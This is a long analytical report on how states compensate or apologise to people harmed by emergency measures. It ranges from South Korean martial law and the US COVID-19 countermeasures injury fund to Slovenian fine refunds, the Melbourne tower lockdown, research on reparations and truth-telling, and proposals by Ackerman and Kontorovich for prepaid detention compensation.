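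A leader held personally liable would soon run out of money to compensate victims. South Korea has about 52 million people, and paying each of them 100,000 won would cost 5.2 trillion won, or about $3.7 billion. In 2024 Yoon and his wife declared assets of about 7.5 billion won, mostly hers, which would pay 75,000 people, or one in 700. Leaders may also be slow to hand over what they have. A court ordered Chun to forfeit about 220 billion won in bribes. He once told a judge that he had less than 300,000 won to his name, and he had paid only a little over half the forfeiture when he died. Victims would have had the same trouble collecting from him, although none of the forfeited money was meant for them.

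The prospect of paying damages would not have deterred Yoon either, since he was already risking life imprisonment or a death sentence. The example of Chun, whom the courts convicted and a president then pardoned, did not stop Yoon, but it may have affected his subordinates. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Some of them must have known what happened to the generals of 1980, though they surely feared prison more than damages.

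Personal liability could do harm in a real emergency. At the Gwangju rate, compensating twenty people held for a week to stop one bomber would cost 42 million won, about $30,000. If the minister who ordered the detentions had to pay this herself, while other people got the benefit, she might wait for better intelligence until it was too late.

South Korean courts avoid the worst of this by holding officials personally liable to victims only for intentional or grossly negligent wrongs. A minister who honestly misjudges the danger should not be liable. She cannot be certain of that, because judges will decide years later what she knew and intended, but they will rarely have evidence as clear as the evidence against Yoon.

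The rule protects her but leaves the nineteen innocent people without compensation, because they cannot claim it from the state either. The state generally has to pay only if an official intentionally or negligently acted unlawfully. Song reports in *State Liability Recognized Only When Public Officials Are Intentional or Negligent* that the Constitutional Court upheld this requirement by five votes to three, ruling against people whom the government had prosecuted under emergency decrees in the 1970s. In 2022 the Supreme Court made the state liable for arrests under one of those decrees, but only because the decree was unconstitutional. People detained in a valid and carefully managed emergency would still get nothing from the state or the official. In Canada, the state would have to pay them, but an official who acted in good faith would not.

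Victims of a leader who acted in bad faith can sue both him and the state. Performers whom an earlier government had blacklisted for their politics sued the state, a former president and his intelligence chief together. In October 2025 the Seoul High Court rejected the argument that their claim against the state was too late. South Korean law also lets the state recover what it pays from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Under that arrangement, the state could have compensated the people of Gwangju first and then spent decades, if necessary, trying to recover the money from Chun.

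## The COVID-19 pandemic: injury funds, refunded fines and a refused apology

South Korea generally compensates people only if an official was at fault, but a 2005 law in the United States provided for a fund to compensate people seriously injured by emergency vaccines, drugs or devices, whether or not anyone was at fault. By June 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims, and 60 had led to a payment. Elsewhere, governments decided on redress after the harm had occurred. Slovenia refunded fines, but the Australian state of Victoria refused to apologise to tenants it had locked in their homes.

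### Immunity in exchange for a fund

In a pandemic, a government wants companies to produce a new vaccine quickly and pharmacists to give it to millions of people. Both might hold back if a rare side effect could bring thousands of lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, therefore lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services issue a declaration about a specific threat. While the declaration is in force, it shields companies and pharmacists from lawsuits over the products it covers.

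According to the Congressional Research Service, the protection covers any drug, vaccine, test or device for treating, diagnosing or preventing COVID-19, and anyone the authorities allow to prescribe, deliver or dispense one. The exception is wilful misconduct, according to the notice in which HHS, the health department, extended the COVID-19 declaration to the end of 2029.

People injured by a covered product in 2028 will still be unable to sue, even though the emergency use authorisations will have ended by then. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the authorisations end on 26 December 2026 for devices and on 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products, because approved treatments are now widely available.

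The same declaration opens the fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. A person injured by a vaccine, like an innocent detainee, suffered a loss in a campaign that protected everyone else. The two cases are otherwise not much alike, since most people chose to have the vaccine (though some employers required it) and usually nobody wronged the person injured.

### How a claim works

Suppose a 24-year-old man gets a COVID-19 vaccine on 1 June 2021. Four days later he has chest pain, and doctors diagnose myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle. This is a rare but recognised side effect of the vaccine, mainly in young men. He spends three nights in hospital and misses two months of work. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a December 2024 report by the office that audits the federal government for Congress, explains what he has to do to claim compensation.

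He must file a claim, or at least a letter of intent, by 1 June 2022. The one-year limit runs from the injection, not from the first symptoms or the diagnosis. If his doctors did not diagnose the injury until eleven months after the injection, he would have one month left to learn that the fund exists and file.

Staff then check that he has sent proof of the vaccination and his medical records. If anything is missing, they give him 60 days to supply it and close the claim if he doesn't.

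Next, a doctor or nurse practitioner decides whether the injury was serious and whether the vaccine directly caused it. An injury generally counts as serious only if it warranted hospital treatment or led to a significant loss of function. To prove the cause, the claimant needs "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", and showing that the pain began soon after the injection is not enough. This test is hard to meet for a new vaccine, because researchers may not have studied the injury yet. Uncertainty therefore counts against the claimant, whereas in Argentina the ministry must decide in the family's favour when it is unsure about a disappearance.

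An injury table would make his claim much easier, because the fund presumes that a product caused any injury listed for it that begins within a set time. The PREP Act requires the Secretary to draw up such tables, but there is still none for COVID-19, and the one for pandemic influenza took effect only in September 2015, about six years after the H1N1 (swine flu) vaccinations began.

A second medical reviewer, the agency's lawyers and the programme's managers all check the recommendation. If they accept the claim, the fund pays his medical costs and part of his lost wages, but generally only what he could not get from his insurer or anyone else who might owe it. It pays nothing for pain. If his insurance covered the hospital and his employer gave him sick pay, his claim could be accepted and he could still receive nothing. A list from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA,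 2026), the part of HHS that runs the fund, shows that this has happened to other people, including some who got Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, from the H1N1 vaccine.

A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration but may not send any new documents. A panel from outside the programme reviews the file, and a senior HRSA official makes the final decision, which the claimant cannot appeal to a court. By July 2024 the panels had reviewed 392 requests and upheld 389 of the refusals. Most requests concerned missed deadlines or missing papers, so many of these refusals were probably correct under the rules, but the panels also had little reason to change a decision when they could not look at new evidence.

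### What the fund has paid

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the position on 1 June 2026:

| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
| Refused because medical records were missing | 2,944 |
| Refused because the claim was late | 2,633 |
| Refused for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,457 |
| Refused because the product was not covered or not specified | 264 |
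| Accepted and paid | 60 |
| Accepted, amount not yet settled | 45 |
| Accepted, but with no losses the fund could pay | 4 |

The fund has accepted 109 of the 7,407 claims it has decided, or about 1.5 per cent. A low rate is not in itself a scandal, because anyone can file a claim, and when hundreds of millions of doses are given, many recipients will fall ill in the following weeks by coincidence. Some of the 14,152 claimants were surely mistaken about the cause.

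Missing records and late filing account for more than three-quarters of the refusals, and in those 5,577 cases HRSA never ruled on whether the product had injured the person. Of the claims it accepted or refused on medical grounds, it accepted about 7 per cent.

The sums have mostly been small. By June 2024, according to GAO, 14 people had received a total of about $419,000 for injuries from COVID-19 products. One of them got $370,376, and the other 13 got an average of less than $4,000 each. Payments for H1N1 vaccine injuries came to $6.1 million, and the largest was nearly $2.3 million, so the fund can pay a great deal to someone with large uninsured losses. But HRSA (2025) also lists a payment of only $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

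Claims also take a long time to decide. The programme received 491 claims in its first decade and had four members of staff when the pandemic began. It then received 4,721 claims in the 2021 fiscal year and 6,156 in the next. People had to post their claims until September 2021, and staff typed them into a computer. HRSA decided only 91 claims in the 2022 fiscal year, when it also hired 32 more people. By June 2024 a claim that went through medical review took two years on average. HRSA has since decided about 2,300 claims a year, and at that rate it will need nearly three more years to decide the remaining claims.

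### The ordinary vaccine programme

Americans injured by routine vaccines use a different scheme, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. It too pays without proof of fault, but it treats claimants better in almost every respect. They have three years to file and can receive up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Judicial officers called special masters decide their claims, and claimants can appeal to higher courts. They can also turn down an award and sue, although a 2011 Supreme Court ruling greatly limited what they can sue for.

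The programme has long had an injury table, but it can also pay for an unlisted injury if the claimant shows that the vaccine caused it (HRSA, 2026). HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) includes settlements among the ways to win compensation, so the two sides can compromise over a doubtful case. The countermeasures fund's procedure has no settlement stage.

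CIDRAP's *HHS launches new major vaccine injury intuitive* cites an estimate from the Partnership to Fight Infectious Disease that the ordinary programme compensated about one person per million doses between 2006 and 2024. Americans had received some 676 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. Even if all 60 payments were for vaccines, the countermeasures fund has paid about one person per eleven million doses. The comparison is rough, because the vaccines have different side effects and nearly half the COVID-19 claims are undecided, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

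CIDRAP reports that more than 2,000 people filed claims with the ordinary programme in 2021, up from 386 ten years earlier, and that a claim now takes two to three years. Congress has never raised the programme's $250,000 limit.

### Bills and a missing table

On 14 July 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let people bring COVID-19 vaccine claims in the ordinary programme. In *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), Doggett's office criticised the countermeasures fund for making "only nominal payouts for the very few approved".

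The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would also give claimants five years to file, set the award for a death at $600,000 and raise the limit for pain and suffering to the same amount. It would require at least ten special masters, up from a current maximum of eight. To pay for this, it would raise the tax on vaccines from 75 cents to $2.20. When a vaccine is added to the ordinary programme, existing law gives people two years to claim for injuries up to eight years old, so many people who missed the one-year deadline in 2022 would get another chance to claim. But they could not reject an award and sue in the usual way, because the bill keeps the PREP Act's immunity.

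The *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025), which Representative Paul Gosar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives a year earlier, takes the opposite approach and would end the liability shield for vaccine manufacturers. That would help people who can afford a long lawsuit and prove what caused their injury, but it would do much less for a claimant with $4,000 of unpaid bills. Manufacturers might also be slower to help in the next pandemic. There is no report that Congress has passed either bill.

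HHS could help claimants without Congress by issuing the missing injury table. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reports that the department planned to propose one in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027. The fund's regulations give people with a newly listed injury a new one-year period to file, so a table could allow some late claims and make others easier to prove.

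The difficulty is that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., will write the table. He once falsely called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made". Good evidence supports listing myocarditis that occurs within days of vaccination. But if Kennedy's department also listed illnesses that the vaccine does not cause, the fund would pay people for illnesses that were coincidental, and the government would seem to confirm a falsehood. In October 2026 Kennedy announced a vaccine injury clinic and a plan to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries, but neither changes who can get compensation.

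### Why an advance promise paid so few people

The PREP Act offered legal immunity to manufacturers and pharmacists and compensation to injured people, but the immunity was much easier to get. Manufacturers and pharmacists received it as soon as the declaration took effect, without applying or proving anything. Injured people had to find out about the fund, apply within a year, collect their records and meet a demanding standard of proof, while four employees handled thousands of claims.

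The promise to compensate the injured specifies who pays and which losses count, but it sets no deadline for a decision. It is hardly binding, because claimants cannot challenge a refusal in court. Canada's no-fault duty to compensate people harmed by emergency measures at least allows an appeal to a judge.

The PREP Act suggests that promising redress before anyone knows who the victims will be can be a weakness as well as an advantage. In 2005 the manufacturers knew the law would affect them and could refuse to make emergency vaccines unless they got protection. The people who would need the fund in 2021 did not yet know they would need it, so they could not organise to ask for a longer deadline or a right of appeal. Japanese American survivors, who campaigned after they had been wronged, won a law that required the government to search for them.

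Inexperience was probably part of the problem too. The programme received only two claims in 2018, so it had little reason to keep more staff, but it also had no plan for expanding in a pandemic.

### Refunded fines in Slovenia and Spain

Slovenia had made no such promise beforehand but paid far more people. In May 2021 its Constitutional Court held that the law on communicable diseases had given the government too much discretion to restrict movement and gatherings. The court objected to the legal basis of the restrictions and did not find that they were useless against the virus. In September 2023 parliament passed a law to refund fines for breaking the restrictions and end the remaining cases. The government put the total at roughly 62,000 cases and €5.7 million, or about €90 per case.

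Refunding the fines was politically easier because the government that issued the rules had lost power in 2022, so the ministers who proposed the refunds were not admitting their own mistake. Refunds are also simple to administer, since the state already knows whom it fined and how much they paid, and nobody has to prove what caused an injury.

A refund goes only to people who were fined for breaking the rules. Someone who obeyed the same rules and missed her father's funeral got nothing. She may have lost far more than €90, but officials have no record of it, and a government could not easily pay everyone who stayed at home.

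On 14 July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the home confinement of spring 2020 was unconstitutional. The government had declared a state of alarm, but the majority thought that such a severe restriction on movement needed a state of exception, which requires parliament's approval in advance. Police had reported more than a million people for breaking the rules. The court allowed people to contest their fines, and the government began to refund them that autumn. But the court said the ruling did not in itself entitle anyone to compensation from the state, because citizens had been under a legal duty to put up with the restrictions.

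### The Melbourne towers

On the afternoon of 4 July 2020, the government of Victoria locked down nine public housing towers in Melbourne, with immediate effect, after a cluster of COVID-19 cases. It acted under a state of emergency it had declared in March. About 3,000 people lived in the towers, many of them migrants and refugees. Some residents learned of the lockdown when they saw police surrounding their building. Residents of eight towers had to stay inside for five days, and those at 33 Alfred Street for two weeks.

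The Victorian Ombudsman, Deborah Glass, reported on the lockdown that December. She accepted that there were good public health reasons for a temporary lockdown, but not for starting it without warning. The acting chief health officer had about 15 minutes to consider the human rights effects before she signed the order. A day's notice would have let officials arrange food, medicine and interpreters. Some residents went short of food and medicine, and people at Alfred Street waited more than a week for supervised time outdoors. Glass concluded that the immediate lockdown had breached residents' rights, including the right to humane treatment in detention, and she recommended a public apology.

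The state refused. Richard Wynne, then the housing minister, said that the government made no apology for saving people's lives. Glass had not asked the government to apologise for something it would do again, which is a familiar difficulty with apologies. It could have defended the lockdown and still apologised for failing to give a day's notice and for what followed from that. When a minister treats the two as one, any apology looks like an admission that the whole measure was wrong.

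An ombudsman can only make recommendations, and Victoria's human rights charter expressly rules out damages for a breach. Residents therefore had to find other legal grounds for a class action, which the state settled in 2023 for 5 million Australian dollars without admitting liability. That is about 1,700 Australian dollars for each of 3,000 people, before any deductions. The residents did not get the apology, though it would have cost the state almost nothing.

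## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Japanese Americans received both money and an apology, while the residents of the Melbourne towers received some money but no apology. The table compares the main cases, and its second column gives the time from the wrong to the first payment under the main scheme. Sums are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Time to payment | Who found the facts | Did the state admit a wrong? | Sum per person | Who got nothing, or less | Release | Later cut back? |
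|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese Americans, 1942 | 48 years | Commission | Yes | $20,000 | People who died before August 1988; most Latin American detainees | Yes | No |
| Burmah Oil, 1942 | Never, under the 1964 ruling | Courts | No, the act was lawful | None under the ruling | All the claimants | No | Parliament cancelled the claim in 1965 |
| Kenyan detainees, 1952–60 | 53 to 61 years | Claimants' lawyers and historians | It admitted torture but not liability | About £2,600 | More than 40,000 later claimants | The settlement ended the claims | No |
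| South Africa, 1960–94 | 9 to 43 years | Truth commission | Through the commission | About $4,000 | Anyone not on the commission's list | No, but amnesties barred some lawsuits | Government paid a third or less of the recommended sum |
| Northern Ireland internees, 1971–75 | No known payment under the 2020 ruling | Courts | Only through the courts | None known | Internees with valid custody orders | No | Parliament barred claims in 2023 |
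| Argentina, 1974–83 | 8 to 17 years | Truth commission and courts | Not in the payment laws | About $75 a day, or $224,000 for a death | Exiles and children, at first | Yes, for damages | Government stopped payments in 2024 |
| Gwangju, 1980 | Over 10 years | Committee, then courts | Through the courts | $120,000 for one man; later awards averaged $36,000 | Victims claiming for mental suffering, until 2021 | Yes, until courts narrowed it | No, courts widened it |
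| Trinidad, 2011 | About 12 years | Courts | Only through the courts | About $15,000 | People whose detention was lawful | No | No |
| Melbourne towers, 2020 | 3 years | Ombudsman | No | About A$1,700 | No group known | The settlement ended the claims | No |
| Slovenian fines, 2020–21 | About 3 years | Constitutional Court | Through the court and a refund law | About €90 a case | People who obeyed the rules | None known | No |
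| US COVID-19 injuries | About 2 years per reviewed claim | Health department | No, nobody was at fault | Mostly small | People who filed late or lacked records | No, but the law already barred lawsuits | No |
| Canadian account freezes, 2022 | No known payment | Inquiry and courts | No | None known | Everyone, as far as is known | Yes | No |
| Seoul, December 2024 | Judgment in 8 months, still unpaid | Courts | Through the courts | About $72 | People who did not sue | No | Court suspended enforcement |

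The states that admitted the most wrongdoing did not pay the most. The US Congress apologised without reservation and paid $20,000 per person, while Argentina paid the family of each disappeared person eleven times as much under laws that contain no apology. Money already paid was also more secure than money still owed. Britain's Parliament and Argentina's government both stopped payments that people were still waiting for, but no government in the table took back money it had paid.

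### When redress comes

The American case is the best evidence that redress comes when victims organise and have allies in power. By the end of the 1970s Congress included two senators of Japanese descent and two representatives whom the government had detained as children. But organised claimants took a generation to appear. *Processing Cultural Trauma* (Nagata, Kim and Nguyen, 2015) describes how former detainees kept silent for decades, many out of shame. Their children, most of them born after the war, began asking questions in the late 1960s and helped to start the campaign. In surveys about 80 per cent of Japanese Americans supported it. Others feared a backlash or thought that money would cheapen what they had suffered.

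Organised claimants do not always win redress, as Khulumani's long campaign in South Africa shows. The evidence that claimants influence outcomes is stronger for criminal trials. *The Data of Transitional Justice* (Dancy and Sikkink 2023) reviews studies in which private citizens seeking redress drove prosecutions of state officials, even in countries with weak courts. Claimants may also influence payments, but those studies did not test this.

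Argentina, South Africa and Slovenia all paid after the people responsible had lost power. A change of regime or government can therefore help, but it isn't necessary. Political apologies come mainly from liberal democracies and from countries leaving authoritarian rule, according to Tilburg University, whose researchers maintain a database of them. Japan, Germany, Canada and the United States have apologised most.

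The fall of a dictatorship does not guarantee prosecutions either. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 transitions to democracy between 1970 and 2010. In 45 of them, the new state prosecuted none of the old regime's agents.

Documents made the most difference where the state had kept control of its files. The surviving copy of DeWitt's report, the boxes at Hanslope Park and the 1974 legal opinion on internment each undermined a position that a government had held for decades. In Argentina and South Korea, so many people had seen or survived the abuses that claimants depended less on official papers. In Canada, the main facts about the frozen accounts were public within a year, but this has not led to any known payment.

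The first Kenyan claims and the later Gwangju claims succeeded because courts were willing to hear them despite their age. American and Argentine courts rejected former detainees' claims as too late, but legislators in both countries compensated them anyway. In Britain, Burmah Oil and the internees won in court, but Parliament then passed laws denying them compensation.

A simpler explanation, which fits more of the cases in the table, is that politicians find it easier to admit a wrong that somebody else committed. Reagan had no part in Roosevelt's order, and Hague and the Slovenian ministers were also judging decisions that others had made. Where the people responsible were still in office, as in South Korea under Roh and in Victoria, victims got less of an admission or none. If this is right, victims usually have to wait until the officials who wronged them leave office, and many die before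 then.

### Emergencies that led to almost no redress

In all these cases, victims got some redress or came close enough to fight over it. That makes the cases a poor test of what causes redress, because victims elsewhere may have been equally well organised and got nothing.

India's emergency of 1975 to 1977 shows that a new government, claimants in power and plenty of evidence do not always lead to a national compensation scheme. Indira Gandhi's government detained more than 100,000 people without trial, and officials pressured or forced large numbers of men to undergo sterilisation. Voters then voted the government out, former prisoners became ministers, and an official inquiry under a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, documented the abuses. India still never set up a national scheme to compensate the detainees, although several states later gave some of them pensions. The new government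 collapsed in 1979 and Gandhi returned to office in January 1980, so those who wanted redress had less than three years to arrange it.

Ethiopia has had several recent emergencies, including a nationwide one from November 2021, during the war in Tigray, when police detained thousands of Tigrayans. OpenGlobalRights' *New trends in transitional justice* describes a 2023 survey of more than 6,600 randomly chosen adults across the country. Over 90 per cent said it would be unacceptable to have no trials, truth commission, reparations or similar response to the recent violence. Yet the government seems to have lost interest in providing one. If one studied only countries that provided redress, such widespread public demand would look like a powerful cause of it.

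A law that promises reparations often leads to no payment. *Accountability for Atrocities Evidence Brief #3* (Golden, 2026) describes a database of 73 official reparations policies that 50 countries created between 1977 and 2022, after civil conflicts or for abuses that preceded a move to democracy. A third of the policies have never paid any beneficiary, and two-thirds included no outreach to the people they were meant to help. Canada is therefore not unusual in having a duty to compensate that has gone unused.

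### What payments do for the people who receive them

Nagata and colleagues draw on a survey of 520 former detainees, all American-born children of Japanese immigrants. They rated several possible effects of the 1988 law on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). The highest average, 5.18, was for increased faith in the government. Relief of negative feelings about the camps averaged 3.34, and relief of physical suffering from detention 3.27. The researchers call the reactions moderately positive, but most averages were below the middle of the scale. In separate interviews with 30 people, more than 40 per cent still mentioned anger or bitterness.

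Older and poorer respondents said they had benefited most, which makes the long delay look worse. The researchers found respondents through camp reunion lists, so they probably missed many people who had bad memories of the camps or of other Japanese Americans. They also surveyed people only once and had no comparison group of detainees who had not been paid redress.

A much larger study from Colombia deals with the problem of comparison. In 2011 the Colombian state promised to compensate more than seven million victims of its long armed conflict, including people harmed by guerrillas and paramilitaries. It could afford to pay only a small fraction of them each year, and nobody could predict who would be paid next. In *Reparations as Development?*, Guarin, Londoño-Vélez and Posso (2023) used this unpredictable timing as a natural experiment. They linked the register of victims to official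 records on work, health, property and schooling to track how people's lives changed after they were paid.

The payments ranged from $4,300 to $10,200 a person, and the average was more than three times a household's annual income. Recipients visited emergency departments 5 per cent less often after one year and 17 per cent less after four. They started more businesses and bought more homes. Their children's school-leaving test scores rose slightly, and first-time university enrolment rose by 24 per cent. Formal employment fell by only 1.7 per cent.

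This is strong evidence that large payments help poor victims, but it does not show that redress works better than other cash gifts. Each payment came with a letter from the state expressing remorse, and the study cannot separate the letter's effect from the money's. Guarin and colleagues also note that big lottery wins in Sweden and the United States did much less for the winners, probably because they were not so poor. A payment of $20,000 probably did not transform the life of a retired American in 1990, and a few hundred dollars for a frozen account would do even less.

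Payments can also divide people. Golden cites a study that found no sign that Colombia's programme had reconciled communities and some sign that it had worsened tensions.

### What apologies do

Researchers know more about what apologies contain than about what they achieve. *Examining the 'age of apology'*, by Zoodsma and Schaafsma, identifies 329 political apologies for human rights violations, from 74 countries. *These Are Not Just Words*, by Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues, analyses the texts of 203 of them and notes that the arguments surrounding many apologies suggest that victims are not necessarily satisfied.

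Other studies survey the public about apologies. *Global perceptions of state apologies for human rights violations* (Schaafsma, 2023) provides data on attitudes to such apologies from 11,023 people in 33 countries. In a related experiment, *Data for "is sorry enough?"* (Schaafsma, 2023), 11,111 people in 32 countries judged the content of an apology that their own country had made or received. Surveys like these are a good way to learn which words people prefer, but few of the respondents can have been victims themselves, so the results provide little evidence about whether an apology relieves the person it is meant for.

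Golden describes a field experiment on another symbolic measure, in which a museum in Chile about the dictatorship increased visitors' support for democracy. That benefits the country, but it may not have made the people whom the dictatorship tortured feel any better.

### What truth-telling does

Supporters of truth commissions often claim that telling the truth heals both victims and communities. Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015), in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?*, tested this claim with an experiment in Sierra Leone, and published the final results in 2016. More than 50,000 people were killed there in the civil war between 1991 and 2002, often by their neighbours, and few villagers had been able to take part in the national truth commission. A local charity, Fambul Tok, held village ceremonies instead. Over two days, around a bonfire, victims described what had happened to them and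 perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The ceremonies involved no punishment or payments.

The researchers chose 50 groups of villages at random to hold the ceremonies, used 50 others for comparison, and interviewed 2,383 people in 200 villages. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone* reports that trust in former fighters rose by 22 per cent, social networks grew stronger and people gave more to shared facilities such as clinics. But mental health got worse. Eleven per cent of people in the ceremony villages showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, against 8 per cent in the comparison villages, and depression and anxiety also increased. Both the benefits and the harms lasted nearly three years.

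Fambul Tok's bonfires between neighbours are quite unlike hearings about what the state did, and the programme might have done less harm with more psychological support afterwards. But the experiment was randomised and had a large sample, so the harm it found should worry anyone who assumes that testifying is good for witnesses. Golden also warns that applicants may suffer when a compensation scheme makes them recount traumatic events in detail. Argentina's daily payment avoids much of this risk.

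The country-level evidence comes mainly from one group of researchers. Dancy and Sikkink recall that two of its founders, Leigh Payne and Kathryn Sikkink, had earlier reached contradictory conclusions about trials and amnesties. When Payne and Sikkink compared their data, about 40 per cent of the entries did not match, so they built a new database together.

Dancy and colleagues compared each new democracy with itself over time, adjusting for factors such as judicial independence. They scored torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment from 0 (worst) to 8 (best). Ten prosecutions of former officials were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. For comparison, the outbreak of a civil war was associated with a fall of 1.4 points. Amnesties did not reduce this kind of violence but were associated with slightly better protection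 of rights such as free speech.

Truth commissions have a more limited record. In a 2022 study summarised by Dancy and Sikkink, people in countries that had held one were more likely to vote and assemble, and the state used less violence, but these countries were no more likely to reform their courts or executive. In a study of 99 countries that had been through civil war, reported by OpenGlobalRights, truth commissions did not make a return to war less likely, though reparations seemed to help slightly. *Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline* (Dancy and Thoms, 2025) covers 118 periods of democracy in 89 countries. It finds that trials, commissions and similar measures may help prevent a full return to autocracy, but do nothing to stop a government from gradually restricting civic groups.

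All these results are correlations. A government that tries its former torturers is probably already more committed to human rights, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this. Dancy and colleagues calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter several times as much as the measured ones to explain away their result, which is reassuring but not proof.

### Whether redress prevents the next abuse

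No study described here can show whether redress makes a government more careful in its next emergency. The finding about prosecutions comes closest, but it concerns officials who face prison after a dictatorship falls. The sample also leaves out long-established democracies such as Canada and Britain.

Single cases do not establish whether redress deters later leaders either. The convictions and payments over Gwangju did not stop Yoon from declaring martial law, but nobody knows how many earlier presidents considered it and decided against it.

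Decades may also pass before the next big emergency, by which time the law, the courts and the people in charge have changed. To measure deterrence properly, a researcher would need to know which detentions ministers considered but dropped because of what they would later owe, and governments seldom publish that.

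## Proposals to fix compensation before an emergency begins

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two American law professors separately argued that the government should compensate innocent people it detains in an emergency, under rules fixed beforehand. Bruce Ackerman of Yale wanted Congress to set the payments by law, while Eugene Kontorovich of George Mason University wanted judges to award them. The United States has adopted neither plan. Critics of the plans raised problems that any advance commitment to compensate would face.

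### Five hundred dollars a day

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) expected terrorists to strike Western cities repeatedly, and feared that politicians would answer each attack with harsher permanent laws. He proposed a short emergency with strict limits instead. After a major attack, the president could declare an emergency, and the security services could hold suspects for 45 to 60 days on less evidence than an ordinary arrest requires. Congress would have to renew the emergency every two months, and the majority needed would rise in steps to 80 per cent.

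In exchange for this power, the government would pay every detainee who turned out to be innocent. Ackerman pointed out that the US Constitution guarantees the market price to anyone who loses land to a new road, but in 2004 thirty-five states paid nothing to people who had spent years in prison for crimes they did not commit. After September 11, bereaved families received as much as $7.6 million, while people the government had wrongly detained in its search for terrorists received nothing.

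In *Before the Next Attack* (2006), Ackerman set compensation at $500 for each day of detention. O'Leary's review in *America* (2006) describes the payments as automatic. Someone held for the full 45 days would get $22,500, more than Congress paid a Japanese American who had spent three years in a camp. Ashmeed Mohammed would have received $5,500 for his eleven days in custody in Trinidad.

The US government detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its antiterrorism campaigns between September 2001 and January 2004. If it had held 5,000 innocent people for 45 days each, Ackerman's plan would have cost:

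5,000 people × 45 days × $500 = $112.5 million

That was about 2 per cent of the FBI's annual budget at the time, so the country could easily have afforded it. But Ackerman wanted the security services to notice the cost, so he would have made them pay it from their own budgets. If an agency arrested 1,000 people and after a week had good evidence against 30, holding the other 970 for another week would cost it about $3.4 million. Its director would have a reason to assign investigators to clearing people before making more arrests.

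Ackerman would pay all detainees promptly, because their families need money for rent and food, and then recover the money from anyone a court convicted. Detainees who were charged when the emergency detention ended but later acquitted by a jury would still be paid for the emergency period, because otherwise prosecutors could save money by charging innocent people.

The book also proposes an opposition-led inquest after the emergency. Canada already requires an inquiry, but *Inquiries as Accountability Mechanisms in Times of Emergency* notes that the law does not require it to have adequate powers. When politicians design an inquiry after the event, they can end up fighting over who appoints it, as in Israel. According to The Times of Israel's *Knesset panel revises bill creating political probe into Oct. 7* (2026), a bill to create an inquiry into the Hamas-led attack of 2023 would let the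 coalition and the opposition each choose three of the six commissioners. The opposition has promised a boycott, and a parliamentary committee kept a provision that would let the coalition appoint the commission alone.

### A right with a price

*Liability Rules for Constitutional Rights* (Kontorovich, 2003) starts from a distinction that the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Suppose a neighbour wants part of my garden. Under a property rule, he must persuade me to sell, and a court will order him off if he takes the land anyway. Under a liability rule, he may take it against my will but must pay what a court thinks it is worth. Liability rules are useful when bargaining is impractical. If a road has to cross a hundred gardens, one stubborn owner could block it, so the law lets the state take the land and pay.

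American lawyers usually treat constitutional rights as protected by a property rule, which means that a court should order the government to stop violating someone's liberty. Kontorovich thinks this works well in normal times but fails in an emergency. The government cannot negotiate with thousands of detainees in a day, and any real terrorists among them would refuse to sell their right to liberty. A judge who finds the detentions unconstitutional must release everyone, possibly including someone with a bomb. Kontorovich says the Supreme Court has never taken this risk. It has found reasons to call mass detentions lawful or has put off deciding, and the detainees have received nothing.

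Setting compensation in advance would give judges another option. In 1944 the Supreme Court could have ruled that holding Japanese Americans was unconstitutional, declined to release them while the danger lasted, and ordered the government to pay them for each day they were held. They would have received money and an official statement that the government had wronged them, four decades before Congress provided either. The army could have kept the camps open, but the cost would have risen every day.

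Kontorovich would use the price only in emergencies and keep the ordinary prohibition at other times. Kontorovich (2005), in *The Constitution in Two Dimensions*, finds a similar switch in the Third Amendment to the US Constitution. In peacetime, the government may not lodge soldiers in a private house without the owner's consent. In wartime it may, in a manner prescribed by law. He reads this wartime provision as a liability rule. He admits that liberty is much harder to price than a spare room, since liberty has no market price. Ackerman's flat rate avoids this difficulty by giving everyone the same amount.

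Judges may also refuse to award money, which is a bigger problem. *Dicey's Nightmare*, an article in the *California Law Review*, compares American courts before the Civil War with those of today. In the nineteenth century, a civilian whom the army wrongly detained could sue the officer for trespass or false imprisonment, and judges did not ask whether the detention had helped national security. Modern judges ask whether the Constitution itself entitles the detainee to damages, give great weight to security, and usually refuse them.

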